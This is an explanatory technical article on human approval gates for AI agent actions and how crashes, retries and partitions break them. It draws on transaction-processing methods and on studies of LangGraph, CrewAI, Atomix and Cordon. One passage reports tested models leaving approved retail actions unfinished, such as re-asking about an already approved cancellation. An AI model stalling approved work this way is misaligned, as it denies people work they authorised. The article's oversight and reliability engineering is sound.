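# Human approval of AI agent actions when software crashes, retries or loses its connection

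## What can go wrong while an action waits for approval

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and operates other software by making tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, and the surrounding program, here called the runtime, executes the function. Some tools only fetch information. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists others, such as those that send emails or update customer records, as action tools. The effect of a call to an action tool is the change it makes outside the agent.

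Many agent actions have effects that are hard to undo, so developers put an approval gate before them, where the runtime holds the action until a person approves or denies it. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends this pause only for high-risk operations, because reviewers who see every action end up rubber-stamping them. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a production work-order system in which 20 of 85 tools require approval.

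A manager may take three days to answer a request, and in that time the process that sent it may crash, restart or lose its connection. Whether the manager's decision still controls the action depends much more on how the runtime stores and recovers its work than on the language model.

### A $150 refund, step by step

Suppose a customer-support agent reads a complaint and proposes a refund of $150 through the company's payment provider. A manager must approve it. The refund then goes through eight steps:

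1. The agent proposes the refund.
2. The runtime saves the request.
3. The runtime notifies the manager.
4. The runtime receives the manager's decision.
5. The runtime saves the decision.
6. If the decision is an approval, the runtime sends the refund to the payment provider.
7. The runtime receives the provider's confirmation.
8. The runtime saves the outcome.

The gate that Pan and Hou describe stores a snapshot of the whole call, including its parameters and the risk assessment, then alerts the approver and suspends that chain of execution. If the call is approved, the gate continues from the snapshot, so the provider receives the amount the manager approved. If the call is denied, it gives the agent the approver's reasons.

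The refund happens at the provider, between steps 6 and 7. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of stop controls in agent frameworks, counts an effect as executed at its commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke it on its own. Proposing a refund or writing "done" in a log therefore does not execute it. In Khan's account, an operator who requires approval before a refund is asserting that no refund happens until they approve it.

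Crashes can break that promise in several ways. In duplicate execution, the customer receives one approved refund more than once. A denial is lost when the refund goes out even though the manager refused it, because the denial came too late, was never recorded, or was recorded but the runtime never checked for it. An orphaned approval is a request, or a granted approval, that no running process will act on any more. A refund has an unknown outcome if the runtime sent it but never received the result. The table covers a crash between each pair of consecutive steps.

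| Crash between steps | What the records show after a restart | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nothing | The proposal disappears. The agent may propose the refund again; otherwise nobody hears of it. |
| 2 and 3 | A pending request | **Orphaned approval**: the manager never learns that there is something to decide. |
| 3 and 4 | A pending request | **Orphaned approval**, if the manager's answer reaches no process that can continue. **Duplicate execution**, if the runtime asks again and acts on both answers. |
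| 4 and 5 | A pending request | After a yes, **orphaned approval**. After a no, **lost denial**, if the runtime asks again and a colleague approves. |
| 5 and 6 | A decision, no outcome | After a yes, **orphaned approval**, if nothing restarts the run. After a no, **lost denial**, if the restarted run does not consult the record. |
| 6 and 7 | An approval, no outcome | **Unknown outcome**, and **duplicate execution** if the runtime simply sends the refund again. |
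| 7 and 8 | An approval, no outcome | **Unknown outcome** again, although the refund has certainly happened. Resending causes **duplicate execution**. |

Once the manager has approved a refund, a crash just before it goes out leaves the same records as a crash just after the confirmation comes in. The customer has the $150 only in the second case, but the restarted runtime reads "approved, no outcome" in both. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested this on an approved migration of customer data, stopping the worker process at three points, five times each. A fresh process permitted the next step in none of the five runs that stopped before the database commit, and in none of the five that stopped after the commit but before the system had saved the final record. It permitted the next step in all five runs that stopped after that save. The system was cautious by design, so work that had succeeded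 looked unfinished until the final record was saved.

Writing "about to send" just before step 6 would help with only some failures. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a runtime that reserves each action in a ledger and marks it as in flight before sending it, then injected ten kinds of fault. One was a crash after the reservation, where the missing mark shows that the action cannot have reached the provider. Three others were a crash in flight before the effect, a lost response, and a crash after the effect but before the ledger entry was complete. The mark does not distinguish these three, because a refund is recorded as "in flight" whether it never left or has already arrived. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, has the same problem, because a crash can leave an attempt recorded as claimed, with its spending allowance used up and no result saved.

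Some requests are orphaned without any crash. In one set of tests in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026), the pending work was lost when the store was empty. When an approval for the original request was then sent on a different conversation thread, the requests on both threads stayed pending.

### At least once, at most once, exactly once

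The runtime may find an approval for a $150 refund but no record of the outcome. If it never sends the refund a second time, the customer receives $150 or nothing, which is an at-most-once guarantee. If it resends the refund until a confirmation arrives, the customer receives at least $150 but may receive $300 or more, which is an at-least-once guarantee. The desired guarantee is exactly-once, which means the customer receives one refund no matter what crashes.

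As used here, these guarantees cover how many times an effect happens, not how many times a message is sent. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), which sets out formal rules for how agent frameworks should continue interrupted runs, counts an effect as having happened even if its acknowledgement is lost. A runtime can therefore send the same refund message five times and still be exactly-once, as long as the provider pays the refund only once.

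Khan compared the documentation of several frameworks and found that their guarantees differ. CrewAI's checkpointing is documented as continuing without repeating completed work, which is an exactly-once guarantee. In the LlamaIndex Workflows documentation, developers are expected to make the work before a wait safe to repeat, which is an at-least-once guarantee. A developer who moves the refund code from CrewAI to LlamaIndex Workflows therefore gets a weaker guarantee, with no error message or warning.

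### Why saving and sending cannot be one step

Before agents existed, researchers in distributed computing studied the same problem under the name of rollback recovery. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes the basic method. During normal operation, each process regularly saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, to storage that survives a crash. After a failure, the process loads the checkpoint and resumes from there instead of starting over. For the refund, a useful checkpoint holds the conversation so far, the proposed call and the place in the program where the run stopped to wait.

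Restoring a checkpoint returns the program to an earlier state, but it does not undo what the program has already done to the outside world. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of an automatic teller machine, which cannot recover the money it has dispensed. They model everything beyond the system's control as an "outside world process" that never rolls back. This leads to what they call the output commit problem: before the system sends anything to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends, whatever fails later. In the refund example, this means completing step 5 before starting step 6. If the runtime sends the refund first and saves its state later, a crash in between could return it to a state in which it is still waiting for the manager's answer, although the customer already has the money.

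Saving first removes that contradiction but can leave doubt about whether the refund was sent. The save goes to the company's database and the refund goes to the provider's, so a crash can always happen between the two. The crash may leave a false record if the runtime writes "refund sent" before sending the refund, or no record if it writes it afterwards. Only a transaction covering both databases would prevent this. The classic method, two-phase commit, requires both systems to take part, and a payment provider does not normally let a customer's database join its transactions. *ZeroGate* (2026), an approval system for agents that was tested with cloud storage, has the same problem because no transaction spans the gate's database, the service's database and the cloud store. A process can fail after writing to the cloud but before recording the write, or it can fail before the write and leave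 a recorded permission for an action that never happened.

Even when a service saves to its own database, it may not know whether the save succeeded. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) measured a service that decides whether agents' calls may proceed and stores every decision. In one run, the database saved a record permanently and then immediately crashed, and the service returned an error to the caller. Judging by the code, a caller that retried after the error would have created a second record of the same call. Steps 2, 5 and 8 can have the same problem on a smaller scale.

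*Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) starts from a similar refund. The service pays, but the acknowledgement is lost, and before a replacement worker takes over, the person behind the request loses the right to issue refunds. The checkpoint shows where the run stopped, but not whether the old refund went through or whether a new one would still be permitted. The worker may well be allowed to look for evidence of the old refund but not to send another.

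### Idempotency keys

The natural remedy is reconciliation, in which the runtime checks with the provider whether the refund exists and resends the request only if it does not. This works when the provider's answer is final, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that it cannot always work. Suppose the refund request times out, and either it never arrived or it is still on its way and will take effect after a delay δ. A runtime that guarantees the refund in the first case must resend the request within some time T. Let λ be the time a new refund takes to appear in the provider's listing. If δ is longer than T + λ, the runtime observes the same things in both cases before it resends, so it also resends in the second case. The original request then arrives as well, and the customer has $300. The argument fails only if someone can guarantee a maximum travel time Δ, because the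 runtime can then wait for Δ + λ before checking. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

An idempotency key avoids this difficulty. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard last revised in October, defines it as a unique value that the client generates and the server uses to recognise retries of the same request. The runtime sends the same key with the refund and every retry. Under the draft, a server that has already completed the request should answer in line with that completed request, and a server still working on the first copy should return a conflict error. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the server should reject the request. Li's second proof shows that if the provider acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats, all copies of the refund together, including any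 still in transit, have at most one effect. Resending until a confirmation comes back ensures at least one.

How well a key prevents duplicates depends largely on who creates it and when. Li ran agents against simulated services and found that the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every write accepted a key. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or had changed the key when it retried. This is a good reason for the runtime to generate the key itself and save it with the request before sending anything, since a crash would erase a key held only in memory.

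Keys also expire. The payment company Stripe stores the first result under each key and returns it for every repeat, errors included, but it may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old. It then treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. If a run sends the refund, crashes, stays down over a weekend and then retries with a deleted key, the customer could be refunded twice. A three-day wait for the manager is harmless by itself, because the provider has not received the key yet. Pan and Hou's system also keeps keys for 24 hours by default, and it computes them from selected fields of the request. If those fields left out the order number, a customer owed two refunds of $150 on one day would receive only one.

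Even when a system suppresses duplicates, people may not know whether the original action took effect. Xu compared runtimes over 200 pairs of a crash and a repeated request. The full version, with keys, a ledger and reconciliation, produced no repeated effects, while three simpler versions produced 117 each. When Xu switched off only reconciliation, there were still no repeated effects, but the result stayed ambiguous in all 100 known cases of a crash after the effect. In the refund example, the customer would not be paid twice, but the support team could not tell them whether they had been paid at all. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* similarly advises treating the outcome as indeterminate when a request returns a general server error, and not retrying under a new key until the original outcome is clear.

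### Two duties: stop denied work, finish approved work

A gate that lets nothing through fails just as badly as one that allows an extra refund. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two duties. Refusal safety forbids any effect that a person has denied, even if somebody later reverses the effect. Authorization completeness requires every approved action to finish within a set limit, as long as it remains possible and its conditions still hold. The outstanding actions at any moment are those authorised by the latest decision and not yet completed. If the manager approves one refund and denies another, the gate must let the first finish and prevent the second, so it needs to keep track of both.

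A system that blocks denied actions can still fail to complete approved ones. Deng and colleagues gave three current models 100 retail cases each, running every case once with an approval and once with a denial. None of the 300 denied actions took effect, but seven of the 300 approved actions remained unfinished. Some of these failures are understandable, such as one where the model stopped to disclose a price difference and ask for confirmation. Others are harder to justify, such as one where the model carried out the first of two approved cancellations and then asked again about the second.

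An approval system can pass every safety test without ever carrying out an approved action. Suppose a runtime saves each refund request, waits for the manager and then ignores every answer. It never sends a denied refund and never sends a refund twice. Khan's *Resume Means Resume* sets out six safety rules, one of which is that an effect happens at most once. A framework that refuses every resume passes all six, so Khan adds a separate requirement that runs eventually complete. Khan found that pydantic-graph, a Python workflow library, could not resume a run after a crash in the middle of a step, and describes the result as "safety by deadness". An exactly-once guarantee combines the at-most-once rule with the completion requirement, so that an approved refund is sent once rather than possibly never.

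A system designed to always finish its task will sometimes act on incomplete evidence. *LoopSkill* (2026), a control layer for coding agents, never treats a missing response as proof that nothing happened. If a bounded number of checks can't establish what happened, it pauses and keeps the task blocked. This prevents duplicate work but can use up the whole time allowed for the job. Human review can cause similar stalls. AWS warns that approval workflows with no timeout or fallback leave agents waiting indefinitely when no reviewer is available.

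### When both sides are alive and cannot talk

In a network partition, the connection fails but the machines at both ends keep running, whereas a crash stops the process. Each end stops hearing from the other and cannot tell whether it has died, is slow, or has already sent the refund. Elnozahy and colleagues note in their survey that rollback-recovery methods generally assume that partitions do not happen, and that on an unreliable network a message lost because a process crashed cannot be distinguished from one lost in transit. In the survey's model, a failed process also loses its memory and stops. A replacement worker that resumes from a checkpoint relies on this, because a stopped worker cannot send anything.

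Suppose the refund worker loses its connection to the rest of the company's systems but can still reach the payment provider. A supervisor program receives no signal from it, treats it as crashed and starts a second worker from the same checkpoint. Both workers can then act on the same approval. The customer gets two refunds if each worker generates its own key, but only one if both use the key saved with the request and the provider still has that key on record.

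Keys do not help when a manager withdraws an approval. Suppose the manager approves a refund at 10:00, the link between the gate and the worker fails at 10:05, and the manager withdraws the approval at 10:06. The gate's records now show a denial and the worker's copy shows an approval, and each accurately records what reached that machine. Marla and Bhatnagar do not assume that anyone can cancel a remote request instantly, so their scoring counts a refund that was properly admitted but takes effect after a withdrawal separately from one that the runtime admits without valid permission. A worker that has not yet sent the refund could check with the gate again, but it would get no answer while the link is down. The designer must therefore choose in advance whether to block the refund (fail-closed) or let it proceed (fail-open).

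## How transaction systems handled requests that wait

Long before AI agents existed, banks and airlines needed software that could survive a crash in the middle of a payment. They adopted methods called transaction processing. A transaction is a group of changes that a system makes either completely or not at all. When a transaction finishes, it commits, and its changes survive later failures. If it stops early, it aborts, and the system undoes its changes.

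### Actions that nobody can undo

An abort can undo only some changes. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray calls an ordinary database update a protected action because the system can undo or redo it. He calls an action that nobody can undo, such as dispensing cash, a real action. In the Dr. Dobb's interview *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, he gives drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as further examples. A refund through an outside payment provider is also a real action. The company can ask the customer to return the $150, but that is a new action, and the customer may refuse.

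The system keeps a log of protected actions. Each log record names the transaction and holds the old and new values of whatever it changed, so the system can undo the change from the old value or redo it from the new one. The system must write the record to permanent storage before the changed data, because otherwise a crash could leave a changed balance with no trace of the previous one. This is called write-ahead logging. The system also records each commit in the log. After a crash, it redoes transactions that have a commit record and undoes those that don't. Gray, McJones and colleagues describe an early system of this kind in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*. That system also let application programs store their own recovery data in the log.

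For real actions, the system only records what it intends to do while the transaction runs, then performs them after the commit. An approval gate defers a refund in the same way, but it waits for a manager's approval as well as a commit record. Since a crash can also interrupt the deferred actions, Gray gives each one a name, such as a sequence number, so that a restarted system can discard duplicates. An idempotency key prevents duplicate refunds in the same way, as long as the provider checks it.

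In 1981 the largest banks and airlines had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 active transactions at a time, each lasting a second or two. Gray also saw that long waits would cause trouble, because a transaction locks the records it uses, and one that lasted for days would block everyone else who needed them. He suggested that a "sleeping" transaction should hold no locks and, after a restart, continue from a save point instead of being thrown away.

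If the system holds no locks while a refund waits for approval, other people can change the data. A manager may approve a refund on Thursday that a colleague already paid on Tuesday, so the runtime has to check the order again before it sends the money.

### Two-phase commit and the stuck participant

Suppose the company pays the $150 as store credit instead. The order database must mark the order as refunded, and a separate credit database must add $150 to the customer's account. Either one could crash while the other carries on. Two-phase commit makes them agree, with the help of a program called the coordinator:

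1. Prepare: the coordinator asks both databases to get ready to commit.
2. Vote: each database saves its changes in its own log, without making them final, and votes yes. A database that cannot do this votes no.
3. Decide: if both votes are yes, the coordinator writes a commit record in its log and tells both databases to commit. Otherwise it tells them to abort.

Gray compares this to a wedding, where either party can back out until they have said "I do". Likewise, once the credit database votes yes, it can no longer abort on its own. If the coordinator then crashes, the credit database is in doubt. It cannot safely commit, because the order database may have voted no, and it cannot safely abort, because the coordinator may have already decided to commit and notified the order database. It has to keep the customer's account locked until it receives the decision.

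*Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) describes a version of the protocol called presumed abort, in which a restarted coordinator answers "aborted" when asked about a transaction it has no record of. The coordinator must store a decision to commit before announcing it but, as Colyer (2016) explains in a commentary on the paper, it can safely forget a transaction as soon as it decides to abort. This saves messages and log writes. Presumed abort does not help the credit database while the coordinator is still down.

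If the coordinator stays down for hours, an operator may decide not to leave the account locked any longer. Many commercial databases let the operator commit or abort the stuck transaction by hand. Engineers call this a heuristic decision, but it is really a guess. If the operator aborts the credit and the coordinator later restarts with a commit record, the order is marked as refunded but the customer has no credit. Under the XA standard, which many databases and coordinators share, the database must keep a record of what the operator did until the coordinator sends a command to delete it. The coordinator can then report the contradiction, but somebody still has to repair it.

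### How far the comparison with an approval goes

When a refund awaits approval or a database transaction is in doubt, the work is saved and the outcome depends on a decision made elsewhere. The credit database must commit if instructed to, so it cannot set its own deadline for that decision. The runtime has no such obligation for the refund, so it can let the request expire after three days and report to the agent that nobody answered.

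The decision may also not exist yet when a person has to make it. After a restart, the coordinator can use its log to determine what the credit database should do, but restarting doesn't help if the manager never opened the email asking for approval.

Presumed abort applies only partly to approvals. Before the refund goes out, it is safe to treat a missing approval as a no, although this sometimes turns a real yes into a no because a manager's decision can get lost between the click and the database. A coordinator avoids this problem by storing its decision before sending it out. After the refund goes out, the runtime cannot treat a missing confirmation as a no, because the payment provider did not take part in the vote.

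Heuristic decisions have a close counterpart in customer support. Suppose an employee notices that an approved refund is stuck and pays it by hand on the provider's website. That payment does not carry the runtime's idempotency key, so when the run recovers and sends the approved refund, the customer receives a second payment, for a total of $300.

### Queues that survive a crash

Two-phase commit needs every participant to be reachable at the same time, which is hard to guarantee when one of them is a busy manager. Even a simple call from a client program to a server has this weakness. *Queuing* (2012), a set of university lecture slides, notes that either side may be down when the other tries to send something, and that a client may have no way to find out what a failed server did with its requests.

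Bernstein, Hsu and Mann (1990), in *Implementing Recoverable Requests Using Queues*, place recoverable queues between the client and the server. A recoverable queue keeps its entries through a crash, and a program can add or remove an entry as part of a transaction. In one transaction, the server removes a request from its queue, does the work and puts a reply in the client's queue. If the server crashes before the transaction commits, the system undoes the work and returns the request to the queue. A request that keeps failing moves to an error queue after a set number of attempts.

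The client does not need transactions. It gives each request an identifier, and the queue system remembers the identifiers that belong to the last request it stored and the last reply the client collected. A client that crashed around the time of request 17 gets both numbers back when it reconnects:

| Last request stored | Last reply collected | What the client should do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | Request 17 never arrived, so the client can send it. |
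| 17 | 16 | Request 17 is safely stored. The client should wait for the reply and not send it again. |
| 17 | 17 | The client collected the reply but may have crashed before using it. It can read the reply again. |

The system therefore processes each request exactly once, while the client processes each reply at least once. Processing a reply twice is harmless if the client only displays it, but a client that prints tickets could print a second one. To prevent this, Bernstein and colleagues have the client save the printer's next ticket number before collecting the reply. After a crash, the client compares the saved number with the printer's current one to tell whether the ticket was printed. If a device can't be checked this way, they suggest, among other options, asking a person to find out what happened.

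Some requests need human input halfway through, such as a refund that a person must approve. The usual method splits the request into several transactions. Each question goes out as a reply, and the person's answer comes back as a new request. Another method keeps one long transaction and logs every answer, so that the client can reuse the answers if the transaction fails and restarts. The client may reuse an answer only while the new questions match the old ones exactly. After the first difference, it must discard the remaining answers and work out new ones or ask the person again.

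The same rule suits agents well. If a restarted agent proposes a refund of $180, the manager's approval of $150 doesn't cover it.

### The refund as a set of queues

The refund approval fits this design quite naturally:

1. The runtime saves the proposed refund, with its identifier and idempotency key, and adds it to an approval queue in the same transaction.
2. The manager sees the request on a screen and clicks yes or no. The click adds a decision with the same identifier to a decision queue.
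3. A gate program removes the decision from the queue and records it. In the same transaction, it adds an approved refund to a payment queue or sends a denial to the agent's queue.
4. A payment worker removes the refund from the payment queue, calls the provider, adds the result to the agent's queue and commits.

A crash during step 3 can no longer lose the approval, because either the decision is still in its queue, or the gate has recorded it and the refund is in the payment queue. If the manager's screen freezes after the click, the identifier shows whether the decision arrived. Bernstein and colleagues advise users to write such identifiers down on paper in case they forget them.

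Step 4 is still vulnerable because the call to the provider is outside the transaction. A crash between the payment and the commit puts the refund back into the queue, so the worker still needs the idempotency key.

Withdrawing an approval has the same weak point. Bernstein and colleagues provide an operation that deletes a waiting request. If a server has already removed the request from the queue but has not committed its transaction, the operation aborts that transaction and reports the request as deleted. That report is correct for work inside a database, but a worker issuing a refund may already have called the provider. The manager would then see "cancelled" even though the customer receives the money.

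### Telling the manager: the transactional outbox

The manager also needs an email about the request, but if the runtime crashes just after saving the request, it may not send the email. Sending the email first is no better, because the manager may then click a link to a request that does not exist.

A transactional outbox avoids both problems. The runtime writes the request and the text of the email to its own database in one transaction, putting the email in a table called the outbox. A separate program reads the table, sends each email and marks it as sent. If that program crashes, it looks for unsent emails when it restarts. This is a modern form of Gray's deferred real action.

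The manager may still get the same email twice, because the program can crash after sending it but before marking it as sent. This does no harm if both emails link to the same refund request, which accepts only one decision. If each email created its own approval, two clicks could produce two refunds.

An outbox guarantees only that the program keeps sending the email until it records success. The manager may still not read the email, so the request also needs a deadline or a second person to ask.

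### Sagas: repairing what has already happened

Some jobs are too long for one transaction. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel with separate companies. Each booking is a complete transaction for the company that takes it, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agent must reverse each booking with a new transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. He suggests keeping a list of these as the job proceeds. If no program can reverse a step, its compensating transaction may send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

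In their 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed the idea of a saga, a sequence of transactions T₁, …, Tₙ in which each step that may need reversing has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. Either all the steps finish, or the system stops after some step Tⱼ and runs Cⱼ, …, C₁ to undo the completed steps in reverse order. Each step commits separately, so a saga doesn't need to hold locks while it waits for a person.

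This works well for a hotel booking, which the agent can cancel, perhaps for a fee, if the flight is no longer available. It works badly for an email telling the customer that the trip is confirmed. The agent can send a second email to apologise, but the customer has read the first one and may have booked time off work.

Compensation is also a poor way to enforce a denial, because refusal safety forbids a denied effect even if somebody later reverses it. Li likewise counts a double charge as a duplicate even after the agent refunds it. A saga can make the reversible bookings first, but an irreversible action has to wait for the manager's decision.

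### Atomix: holding back what cannot be undone

Two systems from 2026 apply these methods to agents' tool calls. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) places a small piece of code called an adapter in front of each tool. The adapter specifies which resources a call touches and whether its effect is reversible. Atomix runs reversible calls, such as a hotel reservation, immediately and compensates for them if the transaction aborts. It holds irreversible calls, such as an email, until the transaction commits. Meanwhile, it sends the agent a message that the email is queued, and the agent can keep working.

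Before committing, Atomix closes the transaction to new calls and checks that earlier work on the same resources has finished. Transactions carry numbers from a rising counter, and each resource r has a marker, frontier(r). The program directing the agents raises the marker to e only after every transaction on r with a number below e has finished. A transaction numbered e can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it has read or changed.

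A final check can then veto the transaction, and a manager's decision would fit naturally there. But because of the numbering, if a refund waited there for three days, later transactions on the same order could not commit until the manager answered. Gray's sleeping transactions avoid this by giving up their locks.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether systems sent emails from transactions that should have aborted. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure, including timeouts and vetoes. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid emails, while sagas sent 400 and a system that replayed work from checkpoints sent 200. All three sent all 500 valid emails.

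Two older methods also sent no invalid emails once programmers had adapted them to the email tool. The test is therefore stronger evidence for holding back irreversible actions than for Atomix's design. Atomix's main advantage was that it needed less code, with 17 lines per adapter compared with 30 and 50 lines per tool for the older methods. The adapter must also classify the tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

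In another test, GPT-4.1 worked on 30 retail customer-service tasks while 30% of its tool calls failed. With Atomix, it completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. It completed 53% by replaying from checkpoints, which is not a significant difference, and between 0% and 7% with the six other methods.

Atomix runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees exactly-once effects across crashes. It also cannot ensure that two irreversible effects either both happen or both don't. If a transaction contains a refund and an email confirming it, the refund may go through and the email may then fail permanently. Atomix records which one happened and leaves an operator to handle the rest.

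### Cordon: one decision for a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent edits files in a private copy of its workspace, and its messages and other external actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. With these records, it can detect before the commit that a harmless-looking message summarizes a log file containing a password, which a reviewer looking only at the message might miss. An approval covers one action and one recipient for a limited time. If the reviewer says no or does not answer in time, Cordon discards the private copy.

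After a crash, Cordon decides what to do from the state it had saved:

- If the task was ready but had not started running commands, Cordon aborts it.
- If some commands had run, it asks for a manual review, because it cannot tell how far they got.
- If it was still checking the task, it checks again.
- If it had begun to commit, it compares the files with a list it saved beforehand, and then finishes the commit or rolls it back.

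External actions still waiting in the outbox keep waiting, and cancelled ones stay cancelled. Cordon resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Without that evidence, it marks the action for an audit or compensation. A refund with an unknown outcome would therefore go to a person, which avoids a second payment but may leave the customer waiting.

Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks in which an agent's combined steps would cause harm, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An agent without protection caused the harm in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products prevented it in 14 tasks, detected it afterwards in five and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45, but the researchers had designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for.

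They also tested rollback 15 times on scripted mistakes, without a language model. Cordon restored the files in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Resetting and cleaning the files with Git, a common version-control tool, took longer and failed 3 times out of 15 because Git did not restore changed file permissions. These trials involved changes to local files, which are protected actions in Gray's sense, so they did not test rollback of a refund already on its way to the provider.

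The approvals in the 45 tasks were also quick. When the reviewer approved everything, tasks took an average of 31.35 seconds, including the wait, compared with 25.55 seconds for the unprotected agent. If a manager doesn't answer until the third day, there is far more time for the software to crash or the order to change before the refund goes out.

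## LangGraph and CrewAI: one approval, several executions

Developers often handle approvals with an agent framework, a library that runs the agent, saves its checkpoints and provides a way to ask a person for input. LangGraph, made by LangChain, and CrewAI are two widely used frameworks. Both can resume a run from a checkpoint, but in tests both repeated work the run had already finished.

### How LangGraph pauses and resumes

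A LangGraph program consists of nodes, which are ordinary functions, and connections that determine which node runs next. The nodes share a set of values called the state. A component called the checkpointer saves the state under a thread ID, which identifies the run. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes what happens when a node needs an answer from a person:

1. The node calls the function `interrupt()` with a question, such as "Refund $150?"
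2. `interrupt()` raises an exception, the signal that Python programs normally use for errors. This ends the node early, and LangGraph catches the exception.
3. The checkpointer saves the state, and LangGraph passes the question to the program that started the run.
4. The run waits for as long as necessary.
5. When the manager answers, the program calls LangGraph again with the same thread ID and the answer.
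6. LangGraph loads the saved state and runs the node again from its first line.
7. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer, and the node carries on.

Step 6 follows from step 2. Once an exception ends a Python function, the program can't resume that function partway through. The checkpoint holds the shared state but not the line where the node stopped, so LangGraph has to run the node again from the beginning.

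Suppose every customer who complains gets $20 in store credit automatically, and only the $150 refund needs approval. A developer might put both in one node:

```python
def refund_node(state):
    add_store_credit(state["customer"], 20)
    approved = interrupt("Refund $150?")
    if approved:
        send_refund(state["order"], 150)
```

The first run adds $20 and stops at the question. When the manager answers, the node starts again and adds another $20. It does this even if the answer is no, because it has to run again to receive any answer. If the node rejects a mistyped answer and asks again, it runs three times and the customer gets $60 in credit. A random idempotency key created at the top of the node would not help, because each run would create a new one.

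A node that asks several questions can also apply an answer to the wrong one, because LangGraph matches saved answers to questions by their order. Suppose a node first asks a manager whether the customer may keep the item, a question it asks only if the return period is still open, and then asks whether to approve the refund. The manager says yes to the first question a day later, after the return period has ended. The restarted node skips that question, so the saved yes approves the refund. Bernstein and colleagues' rule from 1990, that a program may reuse an answer only for the same question, would prevent this. LangChain instead tells developers to keep the questions in the same order on every run.

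### Keeping other work out of the paused node

LangChain recommends putting the pause before any effects or giving it its own node. In the refund example, one node would add the credit, a second would only ask the question, and a third would send the refund. When the manager answers, LangGraph repeats only the second node, so the credit isn't added again. Any work that has to come before the pause in the same node should be safe to repeat.

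In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a 2026 thread on LangChain's forum, Anthony asked for a supported way to detect the restart after finding duplicate log lines on every resume. The person who replied said that there isn't one and that restarting the node is intentional. An internal flag changes when a run resumes, but it also changes when LangGraph retries a failed node. The person who replied suggested splitting the node or storing a marker in the state to show that the work is done.

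Splitting the node is the better choice. According to LangChain, LangGraph saves a node's output when the node finishes, and a paused node has not finished. The marker would therefore have to go into a separate database, and the software could crash after adding the credit but before saving the marker. Anthony's team decided to split its nodes.

If a node calls another graph that contains the pause, LangGraph resumes by restarting both the inner node and the outer node that called it, so a credit in the outer node is still added twice.

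In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested splitting nodes on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with an approval gate in one node and effects in others. The gate's node ran again on resume in every workflow, but each completed effect happened only once.

Other frameworks do not repeat the work before a pause. In one test in Khan's study, a step produced an effect, asked for approval and received it. The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph each produced the effect twice, while LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK each produced it once. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks keep the results of finished work in the data they use to resume, and LlamaIndex Workflows restores the progress of each step. The comparison excluded CrewAI because its built-in human review takes place after the tool has run.

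In LlamaIndex Workflows, whether the work before a pause runs again depends on how the developer writes the pause. Khan tested two versions in *Resume Means Resume*. When one step asked the question and another received the answer, the earlier work ran once. When a single step waited for the answer partway through, the work before the wait ran twice, as the documentation warns.

### Testing frameworks without a language model

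*Resume Means Resume* examines what happens when a run crashes or receives an answer more than once. Khan tested the versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, CrewAI, pydantic-graph and AutoGen AgentChat available in mid-July 2026. The main tests were short Python programs with fixed inputs and no language model, so any repeated effect came from the framework and not from a model calling the tool again.

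Khan counted effects outside the frameworks' own records. In the tests with a database or a killed process, each effect was a new line in a separate ledger. Because writing that line was the effect, a crash could not make the ledger count an effect that had not happened. A framework's saved state could look correct while the ledger contained a duplicate.

Two of the study's six rules matter here. The exactly-once rule mentioned earlier applies however often the run pauses, crashes or resumes. The other rule covers the use of an approval.

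The consume-once rule requires that a pause accept only one answer and that any later answer have no effect unless the sender explicitly asks for a new branch of the run. A system can meet the second requirement but break the first. For example, if two workers used the same approval with the same idempotency key, the customer would receive $150 once, but the records would show that the company used the approval twice.

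LangGraph handled a single approval correctly. Khan also ran an agent 40 times with each of two Claude models. The tool did not run during the pause, ran once after the approval, and did not run again when Khan sent a second resume command afterwards. The failures occurred when the process died or when several answers arrived at about the same time.

### LangGraph after a process is killed

LangGraph saves each node's result when the node finishes, and a full checkpoint when all the nodes in the current step have finished. LangChain explains that if one node fails, LangGraph does not need to repeat the others in that step because it already has their results.

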